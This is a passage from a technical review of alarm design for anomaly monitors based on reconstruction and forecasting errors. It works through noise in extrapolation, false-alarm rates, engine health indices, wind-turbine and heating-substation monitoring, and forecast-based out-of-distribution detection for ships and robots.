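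Higher-degree polynomials bend more easily and would magnify the noise further. *Stable extrapolation*, a paper on numerical analysis, recommends a polynomial whose degree is much lower than the number of samples.

In video, however, the noise is correlated between frames. Suppose each frame's noise has a correlation of 0.7 with the previous frame's, 0.49 with the one before that, and so on. For a 15-frame window and a forecast five frames ahead, the standard error rises from 0.76σ to 1.35σ for a line and from 2.1σ to 2.9σ for a parabola, because several high errors in a row look like the start of a trend. If the noise is constant over the whole window, perhaps because the VAE reconstructs one street slightly worse than others, it shifts the errors and the forecast by the same amount.

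Correlated noise can also make a forecast look more reliable than it is. Designers often estimate σ from the scatter of the errors around the fitted curve. A curve that follows slow noise leaves little scatter, so the estimate is too low.

### Three forecasts from one curve

The rule requires the last three of seven forecasts to exceed the threshold. On a rising curve, the fifth forecast is the lowest of these three, so the rule is met whenever the fifth exceeds the threshold, and the effective horizon is five frames. In general, if the last q of K forecasts must exceed the threshold, the effective horizon on a rising curve is K − q + 1 frames.

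The other two forecasts provide almost no confirmation. Even with independent noise, the errors in the fifth and seventh forecasts have a correlation of 0.998. Noise that pushes the fifth forecast over the threshold nearly always pushes the seventh even higher. The extra conditions change the result only if the fitted parabola peaks and drops back below the threshold by the seventh frame.

### An obstacle at 20 km/h

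An invented example shows what the forecast gains. A car drives towards an obstacle at 20 km/h, and its camera delivers 20 frames a second. At a distance of d metres, the error without noise is

26 + 400/d².

The error reaches the threshold of 35 when 400/d² equals 9, at 6.7 metres. The car covers 1.4 metres in five frames, so a perfect five-frame forecast would trigger the alarm at 8.1 metres.

A line fitted to 15 noise-free errors triggers the alarm at 7.1 metres and gains only 0.08 of the possible 0.25 seconds, because a line cannot follow the error's upward curve. A parabola triggers it at 7.7 metres and gains 0.19 seconds, but still falls short because the error steepens faster than a parabola does. A line fitted to 30 errors triggers the alarm at 6.4 metres, which is later than a plain threshold test.

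Suppose the errors also contain normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2. On an empty road, they vary around 26 and every alarm is false. The table shows how many frames an hour would exceed the threshold on that road, first with independent noise and then with the correlation of 0.7 described above. The alarm distances are for errors without noise.

| Test | Threshold | Alarm distance (m) | False exceedances per hour, independent noise | False exceedances per hour, correlated noise |
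|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current error | 35 | 6.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Line, 15 frames, 5 ahead | 35 | 7.1 | under 0.001 | 32 |
| Parabola, 30 frames, 5 ahead | 35 | 7.4 | 0.07 | 330 |
| Parabola, 15 frames, 5 ahead | 35 | 7.7 | 1,140 | 4,300 |
| Current error | 32.7 | 7.7 | 30 | 30 |
| Average of last 5 errors | 31.9 | 7.7 | under 0.001 | 7 |

The 15-frame parabola has far more false exceedances than a lower threshold with the same alarm distance. It is sensitive even to single frames, because its forecast is a weighted sum of the 15 errors, with a weight of 1.29 on the newest and about −0.5 on each error in the middle of the window. If one flash of glare raises the newest error from 26 to 33, the forecast rises by 9 and reaches the threshold, although the error itself is still well below it. A brief dip in the error in the middle of the window also raises the forecast.

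The other extrapolations look good as long as the noise is independent, mainly because they average over many frames. A plain average does this too. It lags by two frames, but a lower threshold more than makes up for the lag.

The comparison is fairer if every test has the same false-alarm rate. When the noise is independent and the thresholds give one false exceedance an hour, the alarm comes at 5.7 metres for the 15-frame parabola, 6.9 for the current error, 8.4 for the 15-frame line and 9.8 for the five-frame average. When the noise is correlated, the alarm comes at 6.3 metres for the line, 6.9 for the current error and 7.3 for the average.

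These distances depend on the invented noise, and real errors can have a longer tail of high values.

### When the slope adds information

In the example, a noise-free error of 32.2 always means that the error will cross the threshold in five frames. Setting the threshold to 32.2 would therefore trigger the alarm at the same moment as a perfect five-frame forecast. The slope is useful only if the same error can be followed by different later errors.

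*React or Predict?* (Mahmood and Tran, 2026) studies a sensor that has to send an alarm before a measurement crosses a threshold. It assumes a stable linear system with bell-shaped noise. If each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus noise, for example, the best forecast is always closer to the long-run average than the current estimate is. The paper proves that if the current estimate does not justify an alarm in such a system, no forecast does either. In its simulations, the alarm arrived before the crossing 1.3% of the time, whether the sensor looked one step ahead or five.

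Looking ahead can help when the system has momentum, so that its present value alone does not determine where it is going. In an oscillating system, extending the horizon from one step to five raised the share of early alarms from 35% to 52%. The longer horizon made no difference in a system that had momentum but whose movements died away quickly.

Reconstruction errors on an ordinary road probably behave more like the first system. They fluctuate around a typical level, and a chance rise tends to fade. Extrapolating with a fitted line or parabola extends the rise as if it were a trend.

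Even in the oscillating system, a forecast is not necessarily better than a lower threshold. Years earlier, Martin's *Investigation of Optimal Alarm System Performance for Anomaly Detection* tested two alarms on almost the same system, to predict whether the measurement would leave a range of −16 to 16 within five steps. One alarm compared the current value with a limit below 16, and the other compared the five-step forecast with a limit of its own. The forecast did worse, probably in part because an oscillating value can cross the limit after two steps and be back inside the range by the fifth, the only step that this alarm tested. Mahmood and Tran's results look more favourable to forecasting because they compared it with a test that did not lower the threshold.

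The slope can be informative for a car because its speed varies. At 40 km/h, a five-frame warning requires an alarm at 9.4 metres, where the error in the example is only 30.5. A threshold of 32.2 would still trigger the alarm at 8.1 metres, giving half that warning. The error rises twice as fast at the higher speed, so a good forecast would allow for this. But the car also has a speedometer, so a designer could lower the threshold as speed increases without estimating a slope from noisy errors.

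The slope also helps distinguish an approaching obstacle from a street that the VAE always reconstructs badly. Both may produce an error of 33, but only the obstacle makes the error rise steadily. A forecast captures only part of this difference because it also includes the error's current level. On a street where the normal error is 5 higher, the forecast is 5 higher. Subtracting a slow-moving average of the error before extrapolating would remove most of that offset, but could hide a slow change.

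Medicine has a similar problem with patients' vital signs. *The value of vital sign trends in predicting and monitoring clinical deterioration*, a systematic review, found only two eligible studies. Only one, by Churpek and colleagues, compared trends with current values, and adding the trend made predictions slightly more accurate for every vital sign. Both studies used intermittent measurements. *Association of Continuously Measured Vital Signs With Respiratory Insufficiency* examined continuous monitoring of hospital patients with COVID-19 and found the slope less informative than the average, possibly because frequent measurements contain more short-term variation. The same problem may arise with a camera that delivers 20 frames a second.

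Glucose monitors for people with diabetes use both threshold alarms and forecasts. Puhr, Derdzinski and colleagues (2019), in *Real-World Hypoglycemia Avoidance*, studied 1,424 people who switched to a monitor that also warns when it predicts a dangerously low level within 20 minutes. Among users whose ordinary alarm sounded at 70 mg/dL, the time spent below 54 mg/dL fell from 1.0% to 0.6%. Among those with an earlier alarm, at 80 mg/dL, it fell from 0.6% to 0.4%. This suggests that an earlier threshold and a forecast can each help, and can work together. The evidence is weak, however, because the study had no control group, the two groups of users may have differed in other ways, and the researchers worked for the manufacturer.

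### Alarms that allow for uncertainty

A monitor can take the forecast's standard error into account by raising an alarm only if

forecast − z · standard error > threshold.

The left-hand side is the lower confidence limit of the forecast. With z = 1.28, it is a one-sided 90% limit. If the future error were exactly at the threshold, the limit would exceed the threshold 10% of the time. The false-alarm rate in normal driving is a different quantity, because it also depends on how far normal errors are from the threshold and how many forecasts the monitor makes.

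In the obstacle example, the 15-frame parabola has a standard error of 4.2, so its forecast must now reach 40.4 instead of 35. With independent noise, this cuts false exceedances from 1,140 to 22 an hour, but it delays the alarm to 6.3 metres. A plain threshold of 35 gives an earlier alarm and 0.2 false exceedances an hour. If the window, horizon and σ are fixed, the standard error is constant and the confidence limit is just a higher threshold. The limit is more useful when the uncertainty varies, for example if some stretches of road are noisier than others or the monitor tests several horizons at once.

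Martin's best alarm did the latter. It compares the forecast for each step j with a separate limit,

L + z · √V_j,

where L is the critical level and V_j is the variance of the forecast for that step. The alarm sounds if any forecast exceeds its limit. The designer chooses z to balance missed events against false alarms. A positive z demands that the forecast exceed L by a margin, as the lower confidence limit does. A negative z sets off the alarm even if the forecast is somewhat below L, which can make sense if a missed event costs much more than a false alarm.

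The rule approximates an ideal alarm that sounds whenever the probability of a crossing exceeds a set value. *A State-Space Approach to Optimal Level-Crossing Prediction for Linear Gaussian Processes* (Martin, 2010) proves that the ideal alarm causes the fewest false alarms for any given detection rate if the system is linear and stationary, with Gaussian noise. In tests with horizons from 2 to 24 steps, the approximation outperformed both the lower limit on the current value and the forecast with a single limit. It took about 0.1 milliseconds per decision, compared with 9.5 milliseconds for the ideal alarm at a horizon of five steps.

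This advantage comes from modelling how the measurement normally behaves, which a parabola fitted to the last 15 points does not do. In *Recent Results on "Approximations to Optimal Alarm Systems for Anomaly Detection"*, Martin suggests fitting such a model to the anomaly score from another algorithm, so reconstruction error could be the input. The same paper shows that the uncertainty of the model's forecasts levels off as the horizon grows, whereas the standard error of a parabola keeps increasing. But an approaching obstacle is not part of normal behaviour, so a model of normal driving might predict that the error will fall back just as it starts to climb.

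### Choosing the settings

A designer can choose the window, curve and horizon in five steps:

1. **Start from the response.** Work out how early the alarm must come, and how much of that time a plain threshold already provides. A car braking at 8 m/s² needs 12 metres to stop from 50 km/h. If a plain threshold triggers at 6.7 metres, as in the example, the forecast has to gain at least 5.4 metres, or eight frames.
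2. **Include simple alternatives.** Alongside several windows and horizons, test the current error and a short average, each with a lower threshold.
3. **Set a limit on false alarms per hour.** Run each candidate on recordings of normal driving and adjust its threshold until it meets the limit. This takes many recordings: even with no false alarms in three hours, the true rate could still be as high as one an hour, at 95% confidence.
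4. **Compare the lead times.** Run the adjusted candidates on recordings of the hazard, and count how often each alarm comes early enough for the response.
5. **Check the choice on new recordings.** A setting that came out best among dozens will usually do a little worse on new data.

The third step needs a rate per hour because other rates can mislead. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) tests alarms that predict when drivers will take back control. One threshold gave false alarms in 5.3% of short intervals but in 10% of the longer windows made up of those intervals, and neither figure is a rate per hour of driving. The study also shows why the fourth step counts only alarms that come early enough. At a stricter setting, the alarm caught 33% of all takeovers, but it caught only 20% of all takeovers at least a second ahead.

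Martin suggests a quicker method, which is to choose the longest horizon that keeps the area under the ROC curve above a minimum. This area measures how well an alarm separates events from non-events across all thresholds. With a minimum of 0.95, the chosen horizon for the oscillating system was five steps. But the area includes thresholds that produce far too many false alarms to be acceptable, so it can't replace counting false alarms on normal recordings.

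Prendin, Streicher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a decision support system for post bariatric hypoglycaemia*, followed much of this procedure for people whose blood sugar can drop sharply after weight-loss surgery. They tried horizons of 15 to 30 minutes and alarm levels of 35 to 80 mg/dL on one set of recordings, then tested the best combination for each forecasting model on another. The best model forecast blood sugar 25 minutes ahead and triggered an alarm if the forecast fell below 42 mg/dL, rather than the danger level of 54, because its forecasts tended to overshoot. On the second set, it predicted 84% of the episodes, with one false alarm about every six days.

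The median warning was 10 minutes, less than half the horizon, and a model that forecast only 15 minutes ahead gave the same median. The model that produced the best alarms had the largest average forecast error of the seven that Prendin and colleagues tested, so choosing the most accurate forecaster would have produced a worse alarm.

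## Tracking wear in engines over many cycles

On an ordinary road, a chance rise in the reconstruction error usually fades, so a forecast that extends it is usually wrong. But a worn bearing does not recover by itself, so an error raised by wear tends to keep climbing until someone repairs the machine or it fails. Wear is also slow enough that a damaged bearing may yield hundreds of recordings before it breaks, so a monitor can average over many of them and still leave time to act.

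Sudden faults can't be predicted from a trend in the error, because nothing builds up beforehand. In *Anomaly Detection using Autoencoders in High Performance Computing Systems*, Borghesi, Lombardi and colleagues (2018) deliberately set a supercomputer's processors to the wrong clock-speed policy. The autoencoders' average error jumped to 14.5 times its training level, compared with 1.08 times for new data from normal operation, which made the fault easy to detect once it had occurred. For rotating machines, Ahmad, Styp-Rekowski and colleagues (2021), in *Autoencoder-based Condition Monitoring and Anomaly Detection Method for Rotating Machines*, proposed watching for the "degradation point", when the error starts to rise, to anticipate a failure.

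### From reconstruction error to a health index

*Multi-Sensor Prognostics using an Unsupervised Health Index based on LSTM Encoder-Decoder* (Malhotra, TV and colleagues, 2016) estimates how long an engine has left before it fails. It uses NASA's simulated data on turbofan jet engines, which give 21 sensor readings and three operating settings per cycle (in effect, per flight). One hundred training engines run until they fail, after 206 cycles on average. The records of another 100 engines stop some time before failure, and the task is to estimate how many cycles remain.

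The method first turns each training engine's history into a health index, a number that is 1 for a healthy engine and falls towards 0 as it wears out:

1. **Combine the sensors.** Many of the readings rise and fall together, so principal component analysis replaces them with three uncorrelated combinations.
2. **Train the autoencoder.** It is an LSTM, the kind of recurrent network that SelfOracle's authors also tried, and it compresses and rebuilds sequences of 20 cycles. Malhotra and colleagues trained it on only the first 20 cycles of 80 engines, when the engines were presumably healthy.
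3. **Compute the errors.** The autoencoder reconstructs every 20-cycle sequence in each engine's life. Most cycles belong to 20 overlapping sequences, so the method averages their 20 reconstructions and measures how far the average is from the actual values.
4. **Rescale the errors.** If e_max and e_min are the largest and smallest errors in an engine's life, the index at cycle t is

h_t = (e_max − e_t) / (e_max − e_min).

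For an engine whose errors range from 0.5 to 4.5, an error of 1.5 gives an index of 0.75. The best version of the method squares the errors first, which raises the index to 0.90. Squaring keeps the index high during early wear and makes it fall more steeply near the end.

This formula can't be applied to an engine still in use, because its largest error is unknown until it fails. Malhotra and colleagues therefore used linear regression to find the weighted sum of the three combined readings that best matches the index on the training engines. The same weights then give an index for any engine at any cycle directly from its sensor readings, so this version needs the autoencoder only to produce the regression's training targets.

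### Matching a running engine to engines that failed

The index curve of a running engine covers only part of its life. The method slides this curve along the complete curve of each training engine, up to 40 cycles, to allow for different amounts of initial wear. At each position it computes d², the mean squared difference between the two curves, and a similarity

s = exp(−d² / λ),

where λ is 0.0005 in the best version. If the running engine has completed L* cycles and the past engine failed after L, a match at a shift of t cycles implies a remaining life of L − L* − t. The final estimate is the average of these values, weighted by similarity, over all matches at least 87% as similar as the best one.

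Suppose an engine has completed 120 cycles. Its curve best matches that of an engine that failed after 200 cycles, at a shift of 10 and with a similarity of 0.50, which implies 70 remaining cycles. A second engine failed after 180 cycles and matches at a shift of 5 with a similarity of 0.45, which implies 55. The average of the two estimates, weighted by similarity, is 63 cycles.

A healthy engine's curve is nearly flat, so it matches the early part of many past curves about equally well. The method therefore caps its estimates at 125 remaining cycles. Its estimates became more accurate as engines approached failure.

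The table shows the results for the 100 test engines. An estimate counts as acceptable if it is at most 13 cycles too short or 10 too long.

| Source of the health index | Mean error (cycles) | Acceptable | Too short | Too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error, no regression | 18 | 36% | 34% | 30% |
| Regression on an assumed exponential decline | 10 | 60% | 13% | 27% |
| Regression on reconstruction error | 12 | 65% | 19% | 16% |
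| Regression on squared reconstruction error | 10 | 67% | 13% | 20% |

The raw error did much worse than the other three. It rose with age on average, but its level at a given fraction of engine life varied considerably between engines. The regression probably helps because it fits one formula to all the training engines, which smooths out some of this variation.

The autoencoder's advantage over the exponential assumption is small. Both have a mean error of 10 cycles, and a difference of seven acceptable estimates in 100 could be due to chance. On a second dataset, from a milling machine, the first principal component alone did better than the autoencoder for one material and worse for the other. The autoencoder's main benefit is that it requires no assumption about how health declines. Even with the best version, one engine in five failed more than ten cycles earlier than estimated, so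 an operator would have to schedule repairs well before the estimated time of failure.

### Extending the curve to a threshold

Malhotra and colleagues wanted to replace an older approach, which fits a line or an exponential curve to the health index and extends it to the level at which the machine is expected to fail. The older approach needs no records of past failures, but the estimated failure time can depend heavily on which shape is assumed.

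Suppose an engine's error was 1 unit above its healthy level at cycle 150 and 2 units above it at cycle 170, and that such engines fail at 8 units. A straight line through the two points reaches 8 at cycle 290, leaving 120 cycles. An exponential that doubles every 20 cycles reaches 8 at cycle 210, leaving 40. Both curves fit the two readings exactly. More precise sensors would reduce the noise that extrapolation magnifies, but they would not show which curve is right. The failure level is also uncertain if engines differ as much as they did in the turbofan data. Extending the curve only to an alarm threshold predicts when the alarm will sound, which may be long before the failure or just before it.

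Matching takes both the shape and the end point from past machines, so it needs records of machines that ran until they failed. Such records are rare because operators usually repair machines first. The records must also include the kind of failure that the current machine is developing. All the engines in this test had the same fault, a deteriorating high-pressure compressor, and the same operating conditions. If a running engine developed a fault that none of the past engines had, the method would still return an estimate, because it selects matches by comparing them with the best one, even if the best one is poor. A designer could add a minimum similarity below which the system reports that it has no comparable case.

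Malhotra and colleagues had no failures to compare with the reconstruction error for a coal-grinding mill in real use, so they used maintenance costs instead. On the last day before each of three annual overhauls, the error was 2.4, 8.0 and 16.2, and the overhauls cost 92, 279 and 209 (the paper gives no unit). The error was lowest before the cheapest overhaul but was not highest before the most expensive one. Three overhauls are too few to show that the error measures how serious a fault is.

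### Early warnings without an estimate of remaining life

Many recent systems only raise an alarm. Sánchez, Reyes and colleagues (2026), in *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders*, used the same family of simulated engines and counted the last 10% of each engine's life as degraded. In one example, the error stayed low for 180 cycles, began to drift upwards at about cycle 185 and crossed the threshold at cycle 195, with about 22 cycles left. A perfect forecast could have given at most ten more cycles of warning. Sánchez and colleagues propose requiring five high errors in a row, which would delay the alarm by four cycles.

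On the simplest set of engines, the monitor flagged 98% of degraded windows and 3.4% of healthy ones. At one window per cycle, an engine that lasts 200 cycles would get about six false flags while it is still healthy. Because so few windows were degraded, four out of five flags were false.

The definition of health was also favourable, because the autoencoder learned from the first 85% of each engine's life, which nobody can identify while the engine is still running. That period may include early wear, which the autoencoder would learn to reconstruct, so the error would start to rise later. Malhotra and colleagues avoided this by training on the first 20 cycles, about a tenth of an average life.

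Warning times vary widely in tests on real equipment. Jamil, Peeters and Helsen (2026), in *SCADA-free wind turbine drivetrain health monitoring using a physics-informed multivariate autoencoder*, first tested their monitor on a bearing that ran on a laboratory rig until it failed. Vibration was recorded every ten minutes, and they trained the monitor on the first 400 recordings. It detected the fault at recording 537 of 984, about three days before the end of the nearly seven-day test.

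Jamil and colleagues then applied the monitor to ten offshore wind turbines, each with 11 vibration sensors, in which technicians had confirmed 19 faults. With an alarm threshold of five standard deviations above the healthy average, the monitor detected all 19 faults and raised false alarms in 6 of 91 healthy cases. With a threshold of ten, it detected 18 and raised one false alarm, but the alarms came later. They don't report how much later, or how long before a failure any of the alarms came.

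The false-alarm rate is also unclear. The paper says the count covers only the two turbines without faults, which have 22 sensors between them. If so, six false alarms would affect more than a quarter of the healthy sensors. Because an earlier monitoring method identified the 19 faults, the test can't reveal faults that both methods would miss.

The reconstruction error rose gradually for a generator fault but steeply for a damaged planetary gear. Jamil and colleagues say that it rises steeply for most faults of this kind. A slow rise for one component therefore does not guarantee early warning for another in the same turbine.

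The warning was much shorter in Wang, Vidal and Pozo (2025), in *Fault detection in wind turbines using health index monitoring with variational autoencoders*. When a coupling broke in the drive that adjusts the blade angle of a research turbine, the alarm came 2 hours and 40 minutes before the turbine shut down. The monitor smooths the VAE's error with an exponentially weighted average:

Z_t = 0.2 · e_t + 0.8 · Z_(t−1).

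When the error rises steadily, this average lags four readings behind it. At one reading every ten minutes, this delays the signal by up to 40 minutes, a noticeable share of such a short warning. The same delay would hardly matter for a bearing that deteriorates over three days. The study covers only one failure of this kind and acknowledges that the warning was too short for full maintenance planning. Icing and a deliberately roughened blade showed up as sudden spikes, which the monitor detected but did not predict.

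*Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations* (Roelofs, Guevara Bastidas and colleagues, 2025) provides more evidence on false alarms, using data from 93 substations, which transfer heat from a city's hot-water network to buildings. An autoencoder scores the sensor readings every ten minutes. A counter goes up by one for each anomalous reading and down by one for each normal one, and triggers an alarm at 12 or 19, depending on the manufacturer. An alarm therefore takes at least two or three hours of mostly anomalous readings.

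The version that Roelofs and colleagues prefer detected 60% of 55 faults before the customer reported them, 3.9 days ahead on average. Its precision was 92%, with about three false alarms in 65 fault-free weeks. But the test contained almost as many faults as fault-free weeks, and faults are much rarer in practice. Three false alarms in 65 weeks is 2.4 per substation per year. Customers report about 1.5 incidents per substation per year, so even if the monitor caught 60% of these, only about one alarm in four would be genuine.

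The 3.9-day figure also includes faults that did not develop gradually. In one case, someone had left a hot-water controller in night mode, and its target temperature dropped abruptly from 65 to 10 °C. The counter started to climb about 24 hours before the customer called, but that warning time came from the customer's delay in reporting the problem. In another case, a failing pressure regulator intermittently restricted the flow, and the counter rose three to four days before the report.

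The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what happens after each one. In *Acoustic Anomaly Detection for Early Identification of Drill Jamming* (2026), an autoencoder detected critical wear in all 17 drills tested but also raised an alert during the stable phase of 8 of them. The threshold was the 99.5th percentile, and a long stable phase gives many chances to exceed it. The paper argues that this threshold is acceptable because a false alarm leads only to an inspection, while a missed detection can lead to a breakdown.

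### Changes that look like wear

A machine's readings also change with its load. To remove this effect, Sánchez and colleagues trained a second network to predict each healthy sensor reading from the operating settings. They gave the autoencoder the differences between the actual and predicted values, along with the settings. Even so, it detected only 80% and 73% of degraded windows on the two sets with six operating regimes, compared with at least 98% for engines with one.

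Jamil and colleagues instead rely on the autoencoder to infer the load from the vibrations. To check whether this was possible, they trained a network to predict each turbine's power output from one sensor at a time. At six of the ten sensor positions shown, the predictions explained over 90% of the variation in power, but at three they explained only 51% to 59%. A change of load is harder to tell apart from a fault at those three positions.

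Seasons cause a slower drift. Roelofs and colleagues also tested an autoencoder that received the day of the year as an input. It detected 75% of the faults, 5.1 days ahead on average. These figures are better than those for the version they preferred, but some of the detections may have been responses to an unfamiliar season. For one manufacturer, the training data before faults covered only 310 days on average, compared with 704 days for the fault-free cases. An autoencoder trained without data from April may flag April itself, and the shorter training data made this more likely just before a fault. After the pressure regulator that had failed in April was repaired, this version's counter kept rising while the counters of the other two versions fell.

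Maintenance can change what is normal from one day to the next. A new part may run at a different temperature from the old one, so a healthy machine can have a high error after a repair. Malhotra and colleagues trained a new autoencoder after each overhaul of the mill. Roelofs and colleagues started the training data after the last repair that changed a substation's behaviour. Both approaches leave the monitor with little data at first, and if the repair was faulty, the autoencoder learns the fault as normal.

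The sensors can also drift. In *Sensor-error-robust normal-behavior modeling for wind turbine drive train failure prediction*, Chesterman, Nowé and Helsen (2026) studied temperature readings from 136 offshore turbines, where some sensor errors lasted for years. One faulty sensor can raise the reconstruction errors of healthy components, because an autoencoder uses all the readings to reconstruct each one. Chesterman and colleagues trained their autoencoder to work with some readings missing, so an operator can switch off a faulty sensor and keep monitoring the rest. But someone has to identify the faulty sensor first, and a slow drift in a temperature reading can also mean the component is wearing out.

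## Forecasting a robot's future state or safety margin

As an engine wears, a monitor can look for a trend across hundreds of recordings. It has much less time when a ship sails into rising wind or a robot's position sensor starts to fail. For these cases, some researchers forecast the next readings and test the forecast, so that an alarm can warn about the coming minute instead of the past one. Some monitors check whether the forecast looks unfamiliar, and others check whether it breaks a safety limit.

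### Reconstructing a forecast

Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-Adaptive Robots with AI-Powered Digital Twins*, forecast the movements of a ship and a mobile robot and score how familiar each forecast looks. Their system, ODiSAR, is a digital twin, a model that runs alongside a machine and receives its current data. It uses a transformer, a network that can relate any reading in its input to any other, to forecast the next h readings from a window of past ones. It forecasts the ship's forward and sideways speed, turning rate and roll, and the robot's position.

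A second output of the same network reconstructs the forecast. If ŷ_i is the forecast for i steps ahead and ỹ_i is its reconstruction, the reconstruction error is

E = (1/h) · Σ ‖ỹ_i − ŷ_i‖²,

where the sum runs over the h forecast steps. Training minimises this error plus the squared difference between the forecast and what the machine actually did. After training on normal data, the two outputs agree closely on familiar inputs. An unfamiliar input tends to produce an unusual forecast, which the second output has not learned to match.

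The formula doesn't use the actual future readings, so the monitor can compute E as soon as it has made the forecast. A monitor based on forecasting error has to wait for those readings. Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, compared 16-step predictions with the outcomes, so each error was available only after the 16 steps had passed. Their method clearly registered a broomstick hitting a flying quadcopter, although no forecast could have anticipated the blow.

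ODiSAR also differs from an ordinary autoencoder in that both of its outputs start from the same internal representation, so E measures disagreement between two parts of one network more than detail lost through compression. *Digital Twin-based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels* (Isaku, Sartaj and Ali, 2025) describes an earlier version with a separate forecaster and autoencoder. The researchers have not yet compared the two versions on the same data.

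### One threshold for novelty and one for confidence

ODiSAR sets its threshold from the errors on normal validation data:

threshold = μ + 3σ,

where μ is the mean of those errors and σ is their standard deviation. If the errors followed a bell curve, 0.13% of normal forecasts would exceed this three-sigma threshold. Squared errors usually have a longer tail, so the true share is probably higher. It can be as high as 10% for the least favourable distribution.

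Like Stocco and Tonella's retraining method, the system uses Monte Carlo dropout. The variance of the repeated forecasts indicates how certain the model is. For example, forecast turning rates of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 degrees per second have a variance of 0.007, while forecasts of 1, 2 and 3 have a variance of 0.67. A second three-sigma threshold separates low variances from high ones.

The system uses only the reconstruction error to classify a forecast as OOD or not, and uses the variance to label that classification confident or uncertain. Isaku and colleagues suggest that a confident OOD classification could trigger an immediate response, while an uncertain one could go to a human for review.

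This second label was not much use in their tests. On the ship, 33% to 39% of all forecasts were OOD and uncertain, and under 5% were OOD and confident, so a human would have had to review most of the correct alarms. On the robot, the variance never exceeded its threshold, so the system labelled every forecast confident, including the ones it got wrong. Isaku and colleagues suspect that the robot's model was overconfident because its training data had little variety.

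For each alarm, the system also lists the three quantities with the largest reconstruction errors. Roll angle and roll rate were listed most often for the ship, as expected in wind and waves.

### A large difference that comes from the threshold

The ship was a car ferry in a simulator that trains professional navigators. Each run lasted 20 minutes, with one reading per second, while the ferry zigzagged, turned or manoeuvred at random. Isaku and colleagues applied wind, waves and currents from minute 7 to minute 14, the period the monitor had to recognise. The robot drove between five points in a simulated office and recorded its position ten times a second. After it reached the first point, the researchers added random noise to its position, orientation and velocity readings for 80 seconds.

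The comparison monitor uses only forecasting error. All figures are percentages, and the ship's figures combine all manoeuvres and disturbances.

| Measure | Ship, ODiSAR | Ship, forecasting error | Robot, ODiSAR | Robot, forecasting error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 97.5 | 95.4 | 96.5 | 96.6 |
| Normal forecasts passed when 95% of OOD ones are caught | 95.1 | 92.7 | 94.4 | 88.0 |
| F1 for OOD forecasts | 94 | 64 | 89 | 84 |
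| F1 for normal forecasts | 96 | 54 | 91 | 84 |

AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, measures how well a score ranks OOD forecasts above normal ones, whatever the threshold. F1 combines precision and recall at one particular threshold:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

On the ship, ODiSAR led by only two points in AUROC but by 30 points in F1. ODiSAR's score and forecasting error therefore rank the forecasts about equally well, and most of the F1 difference comes from a badly placed threshold for forecasting error. The disturbance filled 7 of the 20 minutes, so a little over a third of the forecasts were OOD. With that share, a threshold that flags every OOD forecast and about 63% of the normal ones would give F1 scores of 64% and 54%.

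In one test, with a model trained and tested on random manoeuvres, the forecasting-error monitor had an F1 of 0% for normal forecasts, so it must have flagged all of them. Its AUROC was 96%.

A better threshold would have removed most of the difference. At the threshold that catches 95% of the OOD forecasts, forecasting error flags 7.3% of the normal ones, which gives an F1 of about 91%. The same calculation gives 93% for ODiSAR.

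Isaku and colleagues similarly describe forecasting error as very sensitive to the choice of threshold. If they set both thresholds by the same rule, ODiSAR has a practical advantage, because its threshold still worked on new recordings and the simpler monitor's did not. But tuning the simpler monitor on normal recordings might make it nearly as accurate.

Either monitor would need a lower false-alarm rate at sea. At the 95% setting, ODiSAR flags 4.9% of normal forecasts. That is about three false alarms an hour at one forecast per minute, or 176 flagged forecasts an hour at one per second.

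ODiSAR performed well on new manoeuvres. When trained only on random manoeuvres, it had an AUROC of 98% and an OOD F1 of 90% over all the ship data.

### Whether the alarm comes before the disturbance

Isaku and colleagues call the method proactive because it flags a future period. But they started the wind at minute 7 by schedule, and nothing in the ferry's earlier movements could have revealed it was coming. The robot's sensor noise also began without warning. In both tests, the forecast could look abnormal for a good reason only after disturbed readings had entered the input, so a justified alarm about the next minute was a response to a disturbance that had already begun.

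One published example seems to contradict this. It shows an alarm for steps 420 to 479 of a ship run, and the disturbance began at step 420, the end of minute 7. If the model used only earlier readings, it flagged this period before the disturbance began, without any information about the coming wind. Either this was a false alarm that happened to coincide with the disturbance, or the input included some disturbed readings.

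Early warning was possible in the ship test because the wind took time to build up. At the rates that Isaku and colleagues give, an 18-knot wind reaches full strength in about half a minute, so an alarm after ten seconds would come before the peak. We can't tell from the reported scores whether the monitor warned that early, because they count all parts of the seven-minute disturbance equally. A monitor that reacted 20 seconds late would still catch 400 of the 420 disturbed seconds, or 95%.

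The comparison with forecasting error doesn't show whether forecasting helps either. ODiSAR's score is available earlier by the length of the forecast, which is 60 seconds in the published example, and this is an advantage over a monitor that has to wait for the outcome. But an ordinary autoencoder that scores the latest readings doesn't have to wait, and it would receive the first disturbed readings at the same moment as ODiSAR. To test whether forecasting helps, a study would need to compare the alarm times of these two.

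Work on general sensor data has the same difficulty. *Possibility for Proactive Anomaly Detection* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2025) forecasts the next values and raises an alarm if the forecast exceeds a limit learned from training data. *Real-Time Proactive Anomaly Detection via Forward and Backward Forecast Modeling* (Olmos and Hasan, 2026) takes the same approach and adds a model that runs backwards in time. The forward model predicts one reading from the previous five. The backward model reconstructs five readings from the one that comes after them, so it can help explain an anomaly but can't warn of one.

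Olmos and Hasan acknowledge that the five input readings may already be anomalous. In an anomaly that lasts 100 readings, only the forecast of the first one has a fully normal input. The other 99 count as successful predictions even if the model misses the first. For future work, they propose a fairer test that counts only alarms raised from normal inputs just before an anomaly starts.

Their accuracy was low even without that restriction. Against the true labels on four datasets, F1 ranged from 0.17 to 0.30 for the forward model and from 0.20 to 0.27 for the backward model. On the PSM dataset, where 28% of the readings are anomalous, the forward model scored 0.17 and the backward model 0.20, while a monitor that flagged everything would score 0.43. The paper also prints identical results for two datasets in its main comparison, so at least one set must be wrong. Olmos and Hasan attribute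 weak results on server data to abrupt anomalies that have no precursors.

### Forecasting the distance to a limit

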